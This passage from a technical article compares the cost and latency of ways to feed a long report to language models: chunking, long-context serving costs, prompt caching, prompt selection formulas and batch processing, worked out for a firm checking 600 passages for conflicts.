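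Overlapping the chunks didn't solve the problem. With an overlap of 1,000 tokens, the character scores stayed at 5 and 7, and the question-answering score with 16,000-token chunks fell from 63 to 54. The models date from 2024, and a current model would probably do much better with the whole text, so the table is more useful for seeing which tasks are hard to split than for choosing a method today.

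Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must outperform a single model once the input is long enough. They assume that a single model's loss grows faster than the input's length, while the total loss from splitting grows only in proportion to it. The second assumption is doubtful for the firm's task, since doubling the report's length would quadruple the number of pairs that might conflict.

### What a long context costs to run

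Short prompts are cheaper for the company running the model. Belcak and colleagues measured how many tokens a group of graphics processors could generate per second at different window sizes. Increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the cost of generating a token 3.6-fold for GLM 5.2, 5.6-fold for Kimi K2.6 and 7-fold for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

A longer context requires more comparisons for each new token. It also takes up more memory, so the same hardware can serve fewer requests at once. The researchers spread request lengths evenly up to the window size, so the typical request filled only about half the window.

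Customers usually don't see this difference, because most providers charge the same price per token at any length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception in January 2026, costing twice as much per input token for prompts over 200,000 tokens.

Belcak and colleagues report savings for their agents on the assumption that providers would pass on the benefit of short contexts through a discount of up to 80 percent. At list prices, the tightest limit cut the SWE-bench Verified bill for Opus 4.5 from \$420 to \$313 but raised it for GPT 5.6 Sol from \$168 to \$203. GPT 5.6 Sol read 54 million fewer cached tokens, which saved \$22, but it wrote 2.2 million more tokens, which cost \$44, and also took in more new text. On the long documents in LOONG, where the agents read only the parts they needed, both bills fell by more than 60 percent.

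### Prompt caching

Those cached tokens were cheap because of prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the token cache from one call and reuses it when a later prompt starts with the same text. The match has to be exact from the first token, so changing a word makes everything stored after it unusable. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for Claude Code, its coding program, states that there is no separate caching for individual files or segments.

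The firm's prompts therefore get almost no discount. If the neighbouring passages come first, the prompt for step 530 starts with passage 528 and the one for step 531 with passage 529. They share four of their five consecutive passages but differ from the start.

Agents with long, fixed instructions benefit much more from caching. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 10,000 tokens of instructions and compared prompts that could use the cache with prompts that couldn't. Caching cut costs by 41 to 80 percent, depending on the model, and the wait for the first token by 6 to 31 percent. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching everything. Lumer and colleagues also warn that summarising or removing old tool results breaks the cache.

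The firm's instructions come to 500 tokens, and recent OpenAI models cache only text of at least 1,024. OpenAI suggests that it can pay to extend a short block of instructions to the minimum, for instance with useful examples. On most of these models, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs a tenth. Over 600 calls, the 500 tokens cost as much as 300,000 ordinary tokens. A block of 1,024 would cost

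$$1{,}024 \times (1.25 + 599 \times 0.1) \approx 62{,}600$$

The longer block would therefore cut the firm's input bill by about 9 percent. But the instructions would have to go at the start of the prompt, so the firm would lose the advantage of having them last.

### When is a selected prompt cheaper?

Navale compares the cost of a selected prompt with that of sending everything at the cached price. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in all the blocks, $A$ the number shown in full and $S$ the number in the short notes that replace the rest. The prices per token are $p_{\text{in}}$ for new input, $p_{\text{cache}}$ for cached input and $p_c$ for deciding which blocks to show. Selection is cheaper when

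$$(A+S)\,p_{\text{in}} + N p_c < N p_{\text{cache}}$$

or, rearranged,

$$\frac{A+S}{N} < \frac{p_{\text{cache}} - p_c}{p_{\text{in}}}$$

If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and choosing the blocks costs nothing, the selected prompt must be less than a tenth as long as the full text to save money. Navale concludes that the main argument for selection is quality, not price. If a model has to read every block to choose among them, and that reading costs as much as cached input, selection cannot save money.

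The firm is in a better position, because keyword and embedding searches cost very little and its prompts are only 1.9 percent as long as the report. But its margin is shrinking as cached input gets cheaper. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached input on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, an assembled prompt saves money up to 24,000 tokens. The limit falls to 12,000 tokens at a twentieth and 6,000 at a fortieth. The firm's prompts are 4,600 tokens long, not far below the 6,000-token limit.

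### The bill for the firm's report

The table compares the firm's options. The last column converts cached tokens into the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same.

| Method | Input tokens (millions) | Equivalent at full price (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report, once | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 600 assembled prompts | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Whole report 600 times, cached at a fortieth | 144 | 3.6 |
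| Whole report 600 times, cached at a twentieth | 144 | 7.2 |
| Whole report 600 times, cached at a tenth | 144 | 14.4 |
| Whole report 600 times, no caching | 144 | 144 |

The cached figures are slightly too low because they leave out the cost of storing the report the first time and of sending the instructions and current passage with each call. Together, these would cost about as much as another 0.8 million tokens.

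Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists input tokens at \$8 per million and cached input tokens at \$0.20 per million. At those prices, one pass would cost about \$2 and the assembled prompts \$22. Sending the whole report 600 times would cost \$29 with caching or \$1,152 without. Output can cost more than the assembled input. At \$40 per million output tokens, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each step adds \$24 to either method that makes 600 calls.

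One pass over the whole report is so cheap that the firm should nearly always include it, at least to judge the structure and look for obvious conflicts. Assembled prompts make sense when every passage needs careful checking and a search can find most of the related passages. They are also the natural choice when the report doesn't fit in the model's window or the model does poorly with long inputs.

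Sending the whole cached report with each of the 600 passages used to be hard to justify, but on Fable 5.2 it costs only a little more than sending the assembled prompts. Because this method doesn't rely on search, it can't leave out a passage that conflicts with the one being checked. Dilution and distraction remain, but the model checks one passage per call instead of all 600 at once. This option suits a strong model and a report whose conflicting passages share few words.

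### Waiting time

The running notes also make the assembled method slow, because step 531 can't start until step 530 has finished. If each call takes ten seconds, 600 calls take 100 minutes. Without notes or recent observations, the harness could make 50 calls at a time and finish in about two minutes.

The firm can keep most of the benefit of both by going through the report twice. In the first pass, parallel calls record the facts and conditions in each passage. In the second, parallel calls check each passage against its neighbours and against the records that a search selects from the whole report. If the first pass sends only the instructions and one passage per call, it adds 0.54 million input tokens, or about \$4 on Fable 5.2.

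Parallel calls can miss the cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, stored text becomes available only once the first response has begun. If the harness sent the whole report in each of 600 simultaneous calls, all of them could be billed at full price, so it should send one call first and wait for the response to start. When requests exceed about 15 a minute, OpenAI can send some to other machines, which may not have the stored text.

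If the firm can wait, batch processing is cheaper still. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists both input and output for Claude Opus 5 at half price in batch mode. Calls submitted together can't use each other's results, so batching suits the two parallel passes but not a chain of running notes.
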